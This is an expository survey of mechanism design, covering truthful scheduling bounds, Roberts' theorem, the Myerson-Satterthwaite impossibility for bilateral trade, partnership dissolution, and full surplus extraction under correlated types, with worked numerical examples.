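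Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism guarantees a factor better than n. For two decades, the best lower bound rose only from 2 to 3. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács then proved the conjecture in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023).

Their proof treats the machines as points and each job as a line between the only two machines that can do it at a reasonable cost. For each job there is a threshold: the mechanism gives the job to one machine if its reported time is below the threshold, and to the other if it is above. The proof finds a central machine that shares one job with each of the n − 1 others, with three properties:

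1. Each of the others could do its shared job in about the same time, z.
2. The central machine's thresholds for these jobs add up to about (n − 1)z or more.
3. When its reported times are just below all the thresholds at once, the central machine gets all the jobs.

The central machine then needs time of about (n − 1)z, although the other machines could have finished the same jobs in time z by working in parallel. Adding a job of length z that only the central machine can do raises its total to about nz, while the best possible finishing time stays at about z.

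Results from 2026 show how much lotteries help. *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026) describes a lottery over deterministic truthful mechanisms whose factor is close to n/2 when n is large. The same five researchers, with some help from generative AI, then proved that no lottery can achieve a factor below (n + 1)/2, even if honesty only has to be best on average over the lottery's outcomes (*Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling*, 2026). Wang and colleagues proved the same bound by a different method.

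The number comes from a simple case in which the central machine has one job of its own and shares one with each of the n − 1 other machines. Every job takes an hour, and the best schedule finishes in one hour. A mechanism that allocates each job separately can't take into account which machine has the extra work, so it can do no better than split each shared job evenly. The central machine then works 1 + (n − 1)/2 = (n + 1)/2 hours on average. Researchers already knew this, but a mechanism that allocated all the jobs together might have done better. Wang and colleagues show that truthfulness limits how much the allocation of one job can depend on the others, and that with enough small jobs this limited coordination doesn't help.

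These factors are for the worst possible combination of running times, whereas the gap is an average over likely ones. The factors are smaller in typical cases. Yiannis Giannakopoulos and Maria Kyropoulou found that, under assumptions of independence and symmetry, VCG's factor grows only like log n/log log n. Restricting the possible types also lowers the factor. If each job takes one of two known times on each machine, Ron Lavi and Chaitanya Swamy's truthful mechanism stays within a factor of 2 for any number of machines. Even then, no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a factor below 1.1, so none always achieves the optimum.

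### Which objectives survive when any preferences are possible

Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 what payments can achieve when the designer cannot rule out any preferences. Suppose there are finitely many alternatives, at least three of them, and an agent's values for them can be any numbers at all. Suppose also that each alternative wins for some combination of values. If a deterministic rule can be made honest in dominant strategies, Mishra and Sen's statement of the theorem says that it must choose the alternative a that maximises

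Σᵢ λᵢ · uᵢ(a, tᵢ) + κ(a)

The weights λᵢ are fixed and never negative, and at least one is positive. κ(a) is a fixed bonus or handicap for alternative a. Economists call such rules *affine maximisers*. *Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem*, by Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan, describes them as weighted VCG, because VCG payments adjusted for the weights and bonuses give agents no reason to misreport.

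Payments therefore widen the choice from the wishes of one dictator to any weighted sum of the agents' values. A designer may count some people more than others or favour the status quo, but cannot, for example, aim to help whoever is worst off. Suppose a town chooses between a park and a school, and wants the smaller of two residents' values to be as large as possible:

| | Park | School |
|---|---|---|
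| Resident 1 | $5 | $20 |
| Resident 2, first type | $20 | $4 |
| Resident 2, second type | $30 | $13 |

The town wants the park for the first type of resident 2, because $5 is more than $4, and the school for the second type, because $13 is more than $5. But the second type would pay up to $17 more for the park than for the school, and the first type only $16. An extra charge for the park high enough to stop the second type from claiming to be the first will also make the first type claim to be the second. The town is as benevolent as one that maximises the sum, but its objective doesn't respond to how strongly resident 2 prefers the park.

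Roberts's theorem depends on allowing a wide range of possible values. Mishra and Sen give an example with two agents, three alternatives and values between 0 and 1, in which an honest rule is not an affine maximiser. They also prove that, even when values are bounded, an honest rule that treats all alternatives alike must maximise a weighted sum of the agents' values.

Auctions and scheduling fall outside Roberts' theorem because each agent there cares only about what it receives. Dobzinski and Nisan hoped that their new proof in *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem* would help extend the theorem to such cases. In the auction with uniform values, the seller's best plan happens to have Roberts' form, with equal weights for the bidders and a bonus of 1/2 for keeping the object. By contrast, when machines differ only in speed, the designer can minimise the finishing time exactly, even though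 that objective is not a weighted sum of the firms' costs.

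## Voluntary participation and balanced budgets

The expected-externality mechanism needs no outside money, but the designer may have to compel some agents to take part. A buyer and a seller can usually walk away. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that, under mild conditions, no bargaining rules can bring about every worthwhile trade when participation is voluntary and there is no outside money.

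### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns one seller who owns an object and one possible buyer. It makes four assumptions:

- Each trader knows only his or her own value for the object, and the two values are independent.
- The seller's value has a positive probability density everywhere between a₁ and b₁, and the buyer's has one everywhere between a₂ and b₂.
- The interiors of these two intervals overlap, so either trader might turn out to value the object more.
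- Both traders are risk neutral, and their utility is linear in money.

Under these assumptions, no mechanism has an equilibrium that meets all three of these conditions: the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does, neither trader expects to lose by taking part, whatever their type, and no outsider adds money. By the revelation principle, this result covers every bargaining procedure, including negotiations that last for weeks.

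The proof is short when both values are uniform between 0 and 1:

1. The buyer values the object more half the time, by 1/3 on average. Efficient trade therefore creates an expected gain of 1/6.
2. A buyer with value b should get the object with probability b, the chance that the seller's value is lower. As in an auction, honesty requires the buyer's expected gain to rise with b at a rate equal to this probability. If a buyer with value 0 does not expect to lose, a buyer with value b must therefore expect at least b²/2, which averages 1/6.
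3. A seller with value s should sell with probability 1 − s. By the same argument, the seller must expect at least (1 − s)²/2, which also averages 1/6.
4. The traders must therefore receive 1/3 between them, but trade creates only 1/6.

For other distributions, let F₁ and F₂ be the probabilities that the seller's and the buyer's values are at most t. The shortfall is then

∫ F₁(t) · (1 − F₂(t)) dt, from a₂ to b₁

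This is positive whenever the intervals overlap. If they coincide, it equals the entire expected gain from trade, as in the uniform case.

A designer who could compel participation would cover the shortfall by making some types lose. In the uniform case, a buyer with value 0 and a seller with value 1 would have to lose 1/6 between them. If they split this loss evenly, a buyer with value b would expect a gain of b²/2 − 1/12, which is negative for values below 0.41. The designer would have to force about 41% of buyers and 41% of sellers to take part.

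Efficient trade can also be possible if the traders' values are correlated. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that it is possible, too, if the traders are sufficiently averse to risk, or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough.

### The best plan for uniform values

In the uniform case, a trade between a buyer with value b and a seller with value s adds d = b − s to the total gain. Its effect on the budget is the buyer's virtual value, 2b − 1, minus the seller's virtual cost, 2s, which equals 2d − 1. Trades with d below 1/2 therefore reduce the budget. Those with the smallest d reduce it most and add least to the total gain, so the designer should give them up first.

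Suppose trade happens only when the difference is at least c. The average difference among these trades is then c + (1 − c)/3. The budget balances when this average is 1/2, which gives c = 1/4. Trade happens with probability 9/32, and the expected gain is 9/64, or about 0.141. This is 0.026, or 16%, below the benchmark of 0.167.

Splitting the difference between the traders' stated values can reach this second best, even though the traders misstate them. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12. The offer exceeds the asking price exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by more than 1/4. For example, a seller with value 0.3 asks for 0.45. A buyer with value 0.6 offers 0.483 and they trade, but a buyer with value 0.5 offers only 0.417, so they don't trade and lose a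 gain of 0.2.

### Traders with only two possible values

The theorem requires values that fill an interval. In Myerson's example, the object is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $20 or $100 to the buyer. The gap is positive in this example, but a small change in the numbers removes it.

Call a seller with a value of $80 or a buyer with a value of $20 reluctant, and the other types keen. Traders will report their values honestly only if the probability q of trade between a keen trader and a reluctant one is at most 25/(50 − y), where y is the keen trader's profit from that trade. A keen seller's profit is the price, and a reluctant buyer will pay at most $20, so q can be at most 5/6. At that limit, the reluctant types gain nothing. To give each of them an expected gain of $5, the mediator would have to lower y to zero and q to 1/2, which would reduce the traders' total expected gain from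 $33.33 to $30.

Now suppose the reluctant types have values of $75 and $25. The price y can rise to $25, so q can be 1. A keen seller expects $37.50 whether he is honest or not, every worthwhile trade goes ahead, and the gap is zero. To get a better price, a keen seller has to claim a value of $75, which loses him every sale to a reluctant buyer. If his value could be anything from $0 to $75, he could exaggerate slightly with little risk of losing a sale, just as users of a shared resource can exaggerate when their types are closely spaced.

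Myerson and Satterthwaite give an even simpler case. The seller's value is $1 or $4 and the buyer's is $0 or $3, all with equal odds. Only a $1 seller and a $3 buyer should trade, and a fixed price of $2 achieves this. If each trader could also have any value in between, with some tiny probability, no mechanism would be fully efficient without a subsidy. By their formula, the subsidy would be about $0.50, the entire expected gain from trade. But the fixed price of $2 would still secure nearly all of that gain, so full efficiency can require a large subsidy even when very little efficiency is lost without one.

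### Who owns the object at the start

A participation constraint protects what each person has before trading, so it depends on who owns the object. Myerson reverses the roles in the first example. The person with a value of $20 or $100 now owns the object, and the person with a value of $0 or $80 may buy it. They should trade only if the owner's value is $20 and the buyer's is $80. The mediator can propose a price of $50. Both will accept it in that case, and at least one will refuse it in any other.

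With compliant traders, the object goes to someone who values it at $75 on average, whoever owned it first. With strategic traders, the average is $73.33 under the original ownership and $75 when ownership is reversed. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that without transaction costs, people would reach an efficient outcome by trading from any initial allocation of property. Myerson treats the honesty constraints as a source of such costs, which explains why the initial allocation matters here.

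### Shared ownership

*Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) studies partners who own shares in something that only one of them should keep, such as a firm or a family farm. The partners' values are independent and come from the same distribution. Partners with equal shares can reach the benchmark whatever the distribution, but a sole owner and one or more possible buyers never can.

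A seller wants to exaggerate the object's value and a buyer wants to understate it. A partner might end up buying or selling, so the two temptations partly cancel. They cancel completely for a partner whose chance of getting the whole firm equals the share he already owns, because on average he neither buys nor sells. He therefore needs no reward for reporting his value honestly.

For two partners with uniform values between 0 and 1, the calculation is:

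1. Efficiency gives the whole firm to a partner with value v with probability v. If he kept his share r instead, it would be worth rv to him.
2. Taking part is therefore least attractive when v = r. A partner of that type must end up with at least r².
3. Honesty fixes how much more or less the other types get. A partner with value v must receive at least (r² + v²)/2, which averages r²/2 + 1/6.
4. The firm is worth 2/3 on average to whichever partner values it more. The partners can dissolve efficiently if their two requirements add up to no more than this, which means r₁² + r₂² ≤ 2/3.

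| Shares | What the partners must receive | What the firm is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.583 | 0.667 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.623 | 0.667 |
| 79% and 21% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.833 | 0.667 |

Cramton and colleagues also describe an auction that dissolves a partnership efficiently whenever that is possible. With two equal partners, the higher bidder takes the firm and pays the other the difference between their bids. In the uniform case, a partner with value v bids v²/2. If the values are 0.8 and 0.4, the bids are 0.32 and 0.08, and the loser receives 0.24 for a half share that was worth 0.20 to her. She would have received much less if the other bid had been slightly higher than hers, so both partners must commit to the auction before they see the bids. When shares are unequal, a larger shareholder also receives a payment before the bidding starts.

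The analysis grew out of a plan by the US Federal Communications Commission to award mobile phone licences by lottery. Before the draw, each of n applicants in effect owns a 1/n share. The draw makes one of them the sole owner, and resale after that can't be fully efficient. The applicants would do better to pool their chances and hold an auction among themselves.

### Outside money

An outsider willing to pay the shortfall can restore efficiency. Under VCG, whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's, the buyer pays the seller's value and the seller receives the buyer's value. Each trader gains the full difference between the two values, and the outsider pays that same amount. In the uniform case the outsider pays 1/6 on average, which is the smallest subsidy that achieves efficiency with voluntary participation.

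The traders receive the whole subsidy, but it increases the total gain from trade by only 0.026, about 16% of its cost. If the subsidy is funded by taxes, and raising a dollar destroys more than about 16 cents of value elsewhere, paying it in full is worse than accepting the gap.

A broker who controls the trade and wants a profit moves the outcome in the opposite direction. With uniform values, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the broker should allow trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. The expected gain from trade then drops to 1/12, half the benchmark, and the broker keeps half of that gain.

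### Many traders

Adding traders narrows the gap quickly. Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989), in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, calculated the best mechanism for markets with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, each trading one unit. For uniform values, they compared it with a fixed price of 1/2, under which a random draw decides who misses out if more people want to buy than sell, or the reverse:

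| Traders on each side | Minimum difference in values for the last trade | Loss under the best mechanism | Loss under a fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 15.6% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 0.18 | 5.6% | 21.9% |
| 4 | 0.11 | 1.5% | 18.3% |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.7% | 16.1% |
| 12 | 0.04 | 0.2% | 12.6% |

The fixed price improves slowly because the random draw excludes people with a lot to gain as readily as people with little to gain.

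The best mechanism has to change whenever the distributions do, but a double auction, in which a single price balances supply and demand, converges to efficiency about as fast. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, found that with m traders on each side, people misstate their values by order 1/m, and the proportion of the gains lost is of order 1/m². The market loses only trades between people whose values differ by roughly 1/m, which make up about 1/m of all trades and are worth about 1/m each. Doubling the number of traders therefore divides the proportion lost by about four. Satterthwaite and Williams (2002), in *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism*, show that no plausible mechanism shrinks the worst-case loss faster.

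A market may need even fewer participants to be efficient when each trader can use several units. Suppose there are two buyers and two sellers, each seller owns one unit, and each of the four would like to have both units. Cramton and colleagues show that this market can be fully efficient when values are uniformly distributed. It amounts to a partnership with two half-owners and two outsiders.

When people must share the cost of something they will all use, the problem gets worse as the group grows. Suppose a bridge costs $1.50 per resident, each resident values it at $1 or $3 with equal odds, and nobody has to pay more than the bridge is worth to them. A large town of compliant residents would almost always build it, since the average value is $2. But in a large town, one person's report hardly affects the decision, so a resident who values the bridge at $3 will claim $1 unless both claims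 lead to nearly the same payment. The town can therefore collect little more than $1 per resident and can almost never build the bridge. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved a general version of this result in 1990.

### How much of the gain traders can always secure

With one buyer and one seller, the gap depends on the distributions of their values. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proved that the best mechanism achieves at least half of the benchmark gain if the values are independent, and that no higher share can be guaranteed for all distributions. In the worst cases, the seller may have the lowest possible value and the buyer the highest, and only a trade between these two extreme types adds money to the budget. The best mechanism uses that money to subsidize trades in which one trader is an extreme type, and excludes all trades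 between two intermediate types. The guarantee of one half also holds in markets with many buyers and sellers where only certain pairs can trade, according to *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026).

The best mechanism can be complicated, so researchers have also studied simple ones. In the *random-offerer* mechanism, a coin toss decides which trader names a price, and the other accepts or rejects it. With uniform values, a seller with value s asks for (1 + s)/2. The expected gain is 1/8, or 75% of the benchmark, whichever trader makes the offer.

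*Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2021) was the first to prove that this mechanism secures a fixed share of the benchmark for all independent distributions, though the share was only about 12%. Bei, Wu and Zhou (2026) raised the proven share to 1/e, or about 36.8%, in *The Power of Simple Mechanisms*. Shang and Chen (2026) constructed distributions for which the mechanism secures only 43.7%, in *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*. Its guarantee therefore lies between 36.8% and 43.7%, below the one half that the best mechanism can always secure.

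A fixed price is simpler still, and it makes honesty a dominant strategy. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that the traders lose at most half of the benchmark gain if the seller's median value is below the buyer's. Without that condition, they can lose almost all of it. Suppose both values are whole numbers of dollars from 0 to 100. For the seller, each value is three times as likely as the value $1 lower, and for the buyer it is a third as likely. Worthwhile trades are then rare, and the two values are usually close together but can lie anywhere in the range. Any fixed price therefore prevents most of these trades, and the best one achieves only about 3% of the benchmark gain. If the seller names the price instead, his best strategy is to ask for $1 more than his value. Every worthwhile trade then takes place, so the gap is zero.

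A designer who insists on dominant strategies, voluntary participation and a balanced budget can use only fixed prices or lotteries over them. In *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*, Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026) study mechanisms that can burn money, meaning they charge the buyer more than the seller receives and destroy the difference. Burning money never helps if honesty only has to be best on average. But it can multiply the traders' gains by an arbitrarily large factor when honesty has to be a dominant strategy and the mechanism uses lotteries, because the buyer and seller no longer have to face the same price. Still, no such mechanism guarantees any fixed share of the benchmark gain.

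These results look much better as shares of total welfare, which includes the object's value to a seller who keeps it. In the uniform case, the object is worth 1/2 on average if nobody trades and 2/3 under efficient trade. A fixed price of 1/2 secures 75% of the gain from trade but 94% of total welfare. For all independent distributions, the best fixed price guarantees about 73.8% of total welfare. *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (Dobzinski and Shaulker, 2026) raises the guarantee to 74.6% by letting the buyer make an offer subject to a minimum price.

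## Correlated private information

The results on auctions and bilateral trade assumed that agents' types are independent, but types are often correlated. For example, collectors who follow the same fashions tend to value a painting similarly. One agent's report is then evidence about another's type, and the designer can use it to check the other's report.

With independent types, a fee that depends on the other agents' reports costs every type of an agent the same on average, because all its types have the same beliefs about the others. With correlated types, these beliefs can differ, so the designer can offer a bet on the others' reports that is fair for one type but loses money on average for another. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988) characterises the auctions in which a seller can use such bets to earn as much as if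 it knew every bidder's value.

### A fee that depends on the other bidder

Suppose two bidders each have a value of 1 or 2, with equal odds, and their values match with probability 0.8. The revenue benchmark is again the average of the higher value, which is 1.6 here.

In a second-price auction, a high bidder gains only when the other is low, which happens with probability 0.2. She then pays 1 for an item worth 2 to her, so her expected rent is 0.2. A low bidder gains nothing, and average revenue is 1.4.

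Now the seller adds an entry fee. A bidder pays 4/15 if the *other* bidder reports 2, and receives 1/15 if the other reports 1:

| Bidder | Chance the other is high | Expected fee | Expected rent | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.8 | 0.8 × 4/15 − 0.2 × 1/15 = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Low | 0.2 | 0.2 × 4/15 − 0.8 × 1/15 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both types are indifferent between taking part and staying out. A bidder's own report doesn't affect her fee, so honesty is still a dominant strategy. The fees raise average revenue by 0.2, to 1.6. The object goes to the bidder who values it most and the seller keeps the whole surplus, so the gap is zero.

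The same method works for any matching probability m above one half. The fee is m(1 − m)/(2m − 1) and the payment is (1 − m)²/(2m − 1). At m = 0.51, the fee is about 12.5 and the payment about 12.0, for an object worth at most 2. In theory the seller still reaches the benchmark, which is now 1.745. At m = 0.5, no such fee can separate the two types because they have the same beliefs. The seller can then earn at most 1.5, for instance by setting a price of 2. A very slight correlation therefore raises what the seller can earn by about 0.25, and this jump is a reason to doubt the assumptions.

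### Which beliefs make it possible

Each type of an agent has a list of the probabilities it assigns to the other agents' possible types. If honesty only has to be best on average, Crémer and McLean's condition is that no type's list is a weighted average of the lists of the agent's other types. If honesty has to be a dominant strategy, as in the example, the lists must be linearly independent, which is stricter. According to *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019), Crémer and McLean had already studied a monopolist's pricing problem in this way in 1985.

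McAfee and Reny (1992), in *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design*, describe how to build the fees from the weaker condition:

1. Hold a second-price auction and calculate the expected rent R(t) of each type t.
2. For each type t, find a bet on the others' reports that costs type t nothing on average and costs every other type something. Such a bet exists because t's beliefs lie outside the set of averages of the other types' beliefs, so a plane separates them.
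3. Let each bidder choose from a menu of entry fees, one per type. The fee meant for type t is R(t) plus a multiple of t's bet.
4. Make the multiple large enough that each type prefers the fee meant for it. Every type then pays exactly its rent.

To see how the condition can fail, suppose an agent has three types, which believe the other agent is high with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Their rents are 0, 0.1 and 0.4. The middle type's beliefs are the average of the other two types' beliefs, so its expected cost from any fee is the average of theirs. A fee that takes the middle type's whole rent of 0.1 therefore costs the other two types 0.2 in total. But to stop both of them from choosing it, the fee would have to cost them at least 0.4 in total.

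Correlation can therefore look strong without letting the designer take all the rents. McAfee and Reny give an example with continuous types in which higher types always expect higher signals, yet every intermediate type's beliefs are a mixture of the two extreme types' beliefs. Even when continuous types satisfy the analogous condition, the designer can get as close as it likes to taking all the rents but may not be able to take all of them.

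Bets can also support plans that ordinary payments can't. The town in the earlier example wanted to help whichever resident was worse off by choosing between a park and a school. Its plan failed because resident 2's second type would gain $17 by claiming to be the first type and getting the park. Suppose a neighbour with no stake in the choice has information that matches resident 2's type with probability 0.8. The town can require anyone who claims to be the first type to accept a bet in which they receive $6 if the neighbour agrees and pay $24 if not. An honest resident breaks even on average, while a liar expects to lose 0.8 × 24 − 0.2 × 6 = $18, which is more than the $17 gained by lying.

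With large enough bets, the designer can get agents to report truthfully under any plan, whatever the designer's objective. McAfee and Reny concluded that such results cast doubt on mechanism design as a model of real institutions, since people plainly earn money from private information. Much of the later research is about which assumption produces these results.

### Risk, limited liability and collusion

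Bidders must be risk neutral. At a matching probability of 0.51, the fee has a variance of about 150. A low bidder who would pay 0.01 to avoid each unit of variance would want 1.5 in compensation, more than the object is worth to her. At a matching probability of 0.8, she would want 0.0002.

They must also be able to pay. Jacques Robert showed that full extraction fails under either risk aversion or limited liability, as *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) recounts. In the two-bidder example, the seller's best revenue depends on how much an honest bidder can be made to lose in the worst case:

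| Largest possible loss | Revenue if values match with probability 0.8 | Revenue if they match with probability 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.54 |
| 6.25 | 1.60 | 1.745 |

For these figures, the seller can use any mechanism in which honesty is bidders' best strategy on average, so it needs smaller stakes than in the second-price auction with fees. If bidders can never lose money, the seller gets the same 1.5 as with independent values. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) points out that full extraction is also impossible in general if bidders can back out after seeing the result. With any fixed limit on losses, slight correlation no longer makes revenue jump.

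Bidders can collude at the seller's expense because their bets are with the seller. At 0.51, if two bidders agree always to report 1, they collect 12.0 each and one of them buys the object for 1, so the seller loses about 23.

*Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) works out the best response to collusion for a planner who supplies a public good to two people. Each person's valuation is high or low, and the two valuations are positively correlated. Neither person knows the other's valuation, but they can collude through a go-between who proposes joint reports and side payments. If they could not collude, the planner would reach the benchmark and leave no rents. Collusion lets people with high valuations keep a rent, and the planner supplies less than the benchmark amount unless both valuations are high.

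The threat of collusion also removes the jump. Laffont and Martimort find that the planner's best plan turns smoothly into the best plan for independent types as the correlation disappears. When the correlation is almost perfect, the planner again comes close to the benchmark. The two people then rarely have different valuations, so the planner loses little by refusing to supply anything when their reports differ, and this refusal breaks up the collusion.

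### Beliefs the designer knows only roughly

The fees also depend on the seller knowing the exact probabilities. Suppose the seller sets them for a matching probability of 0.51, but the bidders know that it is 0.52. A high bidder then expects to pay 0.735 in fees for a rent of 0.48, so she stays out.

The seller can protect itself by giving up a little revenue. If it refunds 0.01 to each bidder, the fees designed for a probability of 0.8 keep both types in the auction as long as the true probability is between 0.77 and 0.807. With the same refund, the fees designed for 0.51 keep both types in only if the true probability is between 0.5096 and 0.5104.

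*Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2018) studies a designer who knows only that each type's beliefs lie in some range. Suppose the high bidder's rent is fixed at 0.2, high bidders think the other bidder is high with a probability between 0.75 and 0.85, and low bidders think so with a probability between 0.15 and 0.25. The seller can offer a choice between a flat fee of 0.2 and a bet that costs 0.3 if the other bidder is high and pays 0.1 if the other bidder is low. High bidders choose the flat fee whatever their exact beliefs in that range, since they expect the bet to cost at least 0.2 on average. Low bidders choose the bet, since its expected cost to them is at most zero.

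Lopomo and colleagues count this as full extraction, but their definition requires only that each type gain nothing under at least one of its possible beliefs. A low bidder who puts the probability at 0.15 expects to gain 0.04. Extraction in this sense is possible when uncertainty is small but not when it is large. If the types' possible beliefs overlap enough, the designer can offer only one contract.

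At the extreme, the designer considers every belief possible. An agent might then be certain of the others' types, so honesty and participation must be worthwhile in every case, as *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (2026) explains. That rules out bets an honest agent could lose. More elaborate mechanisms could ask agents about their beliefs, but *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) summarizes a result by Chung and Ely that limits what this can achieve. Under a regularity condition, a seller who knows the distribution of values and judges each mechanism by the worst possible beliefs can do no better than the best dominant-strategy mechanism. In the two-bidder example, that mechanism charges the winner 2 if both values are 2, 1.5 if only the winner's value is 2, and 1 if neither is, which raises 1.5 on average.

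Data can replace some of the missing knowledge. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) considers a seller who knows that the true distribution is one of several and can observe samples from it. Suppose the matching probability is either 0.8 or 0.6. The bidders know which, but the seller has seen only whether the values of one earlier pair matched. It can commit to these fees before looking at that sample, and keep the result from the bidders until they have entered:

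| | Earlier pair matched | Earlier pair did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Other bidder is high | receive 2/3 | pay 4 |
| Other bidder is low | pay 2/3 | receive 3 |

If the true probability is 0.8, these fees, averaged over the sample, equal the correct fees for 0.8, and the same holds for 0.6. The seller takes the whole surplus without learning which distribution it faces. One observation would be nearly useless for estimating the probability, but *Elicitability* (2025) notes that the samples in this line of work are used to set payments, not to draw statistical inferences. The bidders still need exact knowledge, and the stakes are larger.

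A prediction about a single buyer can play the same role as a second bidder. *Randomly Wrong Signals* (2025) gives an example in which a seller with a fallible machine-learning prediction of the buyer's value extracts all but an arbitrarily small part of the surplus. Suppose the value is 1 or 2 and the prediction is right 80% of the time. The seller charges 2/3 if the prediction is 1 and 7/3 if it is 2. A buyer who has to commit before learning the prediction expects to pay exactly her value, whether that is 1 or 2. A buyer with a value of 1 would refuse to pay 7/3 if she learned the prediction first.

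*Beyond Independent Values* (2026) gives up full extraction in exchange for reliability. It designs auctions for advertising in the output of language models, using an estimated distribution to calculate each bidder's virtual value given the others' bids. In its example, two advertisers' values average 45 and 35 cents and have a correlation of 0.7. If the second bids 35 cents, the first has a positive virtual value when it bids above about 35 cents. If the second bids 47 cents, that threshold rises to about 43. A bidder's virtual value rises with its own bid whatever the seller's estimates are, so a bad estimate reduces revenue but gives no bidder a reason to lie.

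A seller who knows the distribution of each bidder's values, but not how values are correlated across bidders, may not need to estimate the correlation. *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* (2026) cites findings that the second-price auction is then close to optimal in the worst case when there are many bidders. In *Incentive Compatibility and Belief Restrictions*, Ollár and Penta (2025) characterise the mechanisms that give agents an incentive to report truthfully, for designers whose knowledge of agents' beliefs ranges from none to exact.

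The conditions on beliefs can also be weaker if agents overlook some lies. Pastrian (2025), in *Full Surplus Extraction and Consideration Sets*, shows that a type's beliefs need to be distinguishable only from those of types that would consider imitating it. In the example with rents of 0, 0.1 and 0.4, suppose the lowest type never considers claiming to be the middle one. A fee of 0.6 if the other agent is high, with a payment of 0.4 if not, then takes the middle type's rent of 0.1 on average. It would cost the highest type 0.4 on average, so that type has no reason to claim to be the middle one. A designer may also be able to create useful correlation. Krähmer (2018), in *Full surplus extraction in mechanism design with information disclosure*, shows that a designer who controls what agents learn about their own valuations can extract the full surplus if the agents' initial information affects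 only their beliefs about those valuations.

### Same beliefs, different preferences

Zvika Neeman pointed out in 2004 that Crémer and McLean's condition also implies that anyone who knew an agent's beliefs could work out its preferences. Suppose a few bidders value the object at 2 for a private reason, such as owning its companion piece, but have the same beliefs as a low bidder, who values it at 1. Every fee costs these collectors what it costs a low bidder, so the seller can't take their rent without driving low bidders away. With the fees for a matching probability of 0.8, a collector expects to gain about 0.8.

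Heifetz and Neeman (2006) argue in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* that this problem is nearly universal. A designer who is unsure which of two models is right holds a mixture of them. If one of the models contains types with the same beliefs and different values, so does the mixture, however little weight that model gets. The models that permit full extraction are therefore a negligible share of all mixtures, just as one edge of a triangle takes up none of its area. Crémer and McLean had found full extraction typical because they compared only models with a fixed number of types. Their comparison leaves out mixtures with more types, such as a model with four types per bidder that can result from mixing two models with two each.

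Chen and Xiong (2013), in *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction*, reach the opposite conclusion using a notion of "typical" based on how close models are to each other. A tiny change to a model can give the collectors beliefs slightly different from those of low bidders, and the designer can then exploit the difference. They also show that a mechanism that takes nearly all the surplus in one model can do so in nearby models. Barelli (2009), in *On the genericity of full surplus extraction in mechanism design*, had agreed with Heifetz and Neeman, but later work found an error in Barelli's analysis.

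Gizatulina and Hellwig (2017), in *The Generic Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction*, extend the positive result to much more general models, but they agree with Heifetz and Neeman that full extraction is unlikely in practice. They attribute this to the designer not knowing how beliefs depend on types. This seems the better explanation, since tiny differences in beliefs are useful only to a designer who knows them precisely.

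The size of the gap matters more than whether it is exactly zero. If one bidder in a hundred were a collector, the seller would lose only about 0.02. But Heifetz and Neeman also describe an example from Neeman in which a public good is always worth providing, yet the probability that any mechanism can provide it falls to zero as the population grows.

### Bets without an outside banker

In all these schemes the designer takes the other side of every bet. If the budget must balance, the agents have to bet with one another, and an agent who gets paid when another appears to lie has a reason to make it look as if the other lied.

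With three agents, the designer can avoid this problem. Suppose each agent's type is high or low, all three types match with probability 0.7, and the six other combinations have probability 0.05 each. Whenever exactly one report differs from the other two, the agent who made it pays $1 to each of the others. An honest agent breaks even on average, because she pays $2 with probability 0.1 and receives $1 with probability 0.2. An agent who lies while the others are honest is usually the odd one out and expects to lose $1.20. The payments always sum to zero, and the designer can scale them up until no lie is worthwhile.

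Kosenok and Severinov (2008), in *Individually rational, budget-balanced mechanisms and allocation of surplus*, find the general condition, which combines Crémer and McLean's requirement with a requirement that the distribution of types be *identifiable*. A distribution is identifiable if, whenever the pattern of reports differs from it, there is some agent and some type reported by that agent for which the agent's lying alone could not explain the pattern. The designer can then pay the penalties to agents whose lies alone could not explain the pattern. If both requirements hold, the designer can carry out any plan with a non-negative expected total gain, with voluntary participation and a balanced budget, and can divide the gain among the agents and their types as it likes. If either fails, the designer cannot achieve efficiency under these constraints for some possible preferences.

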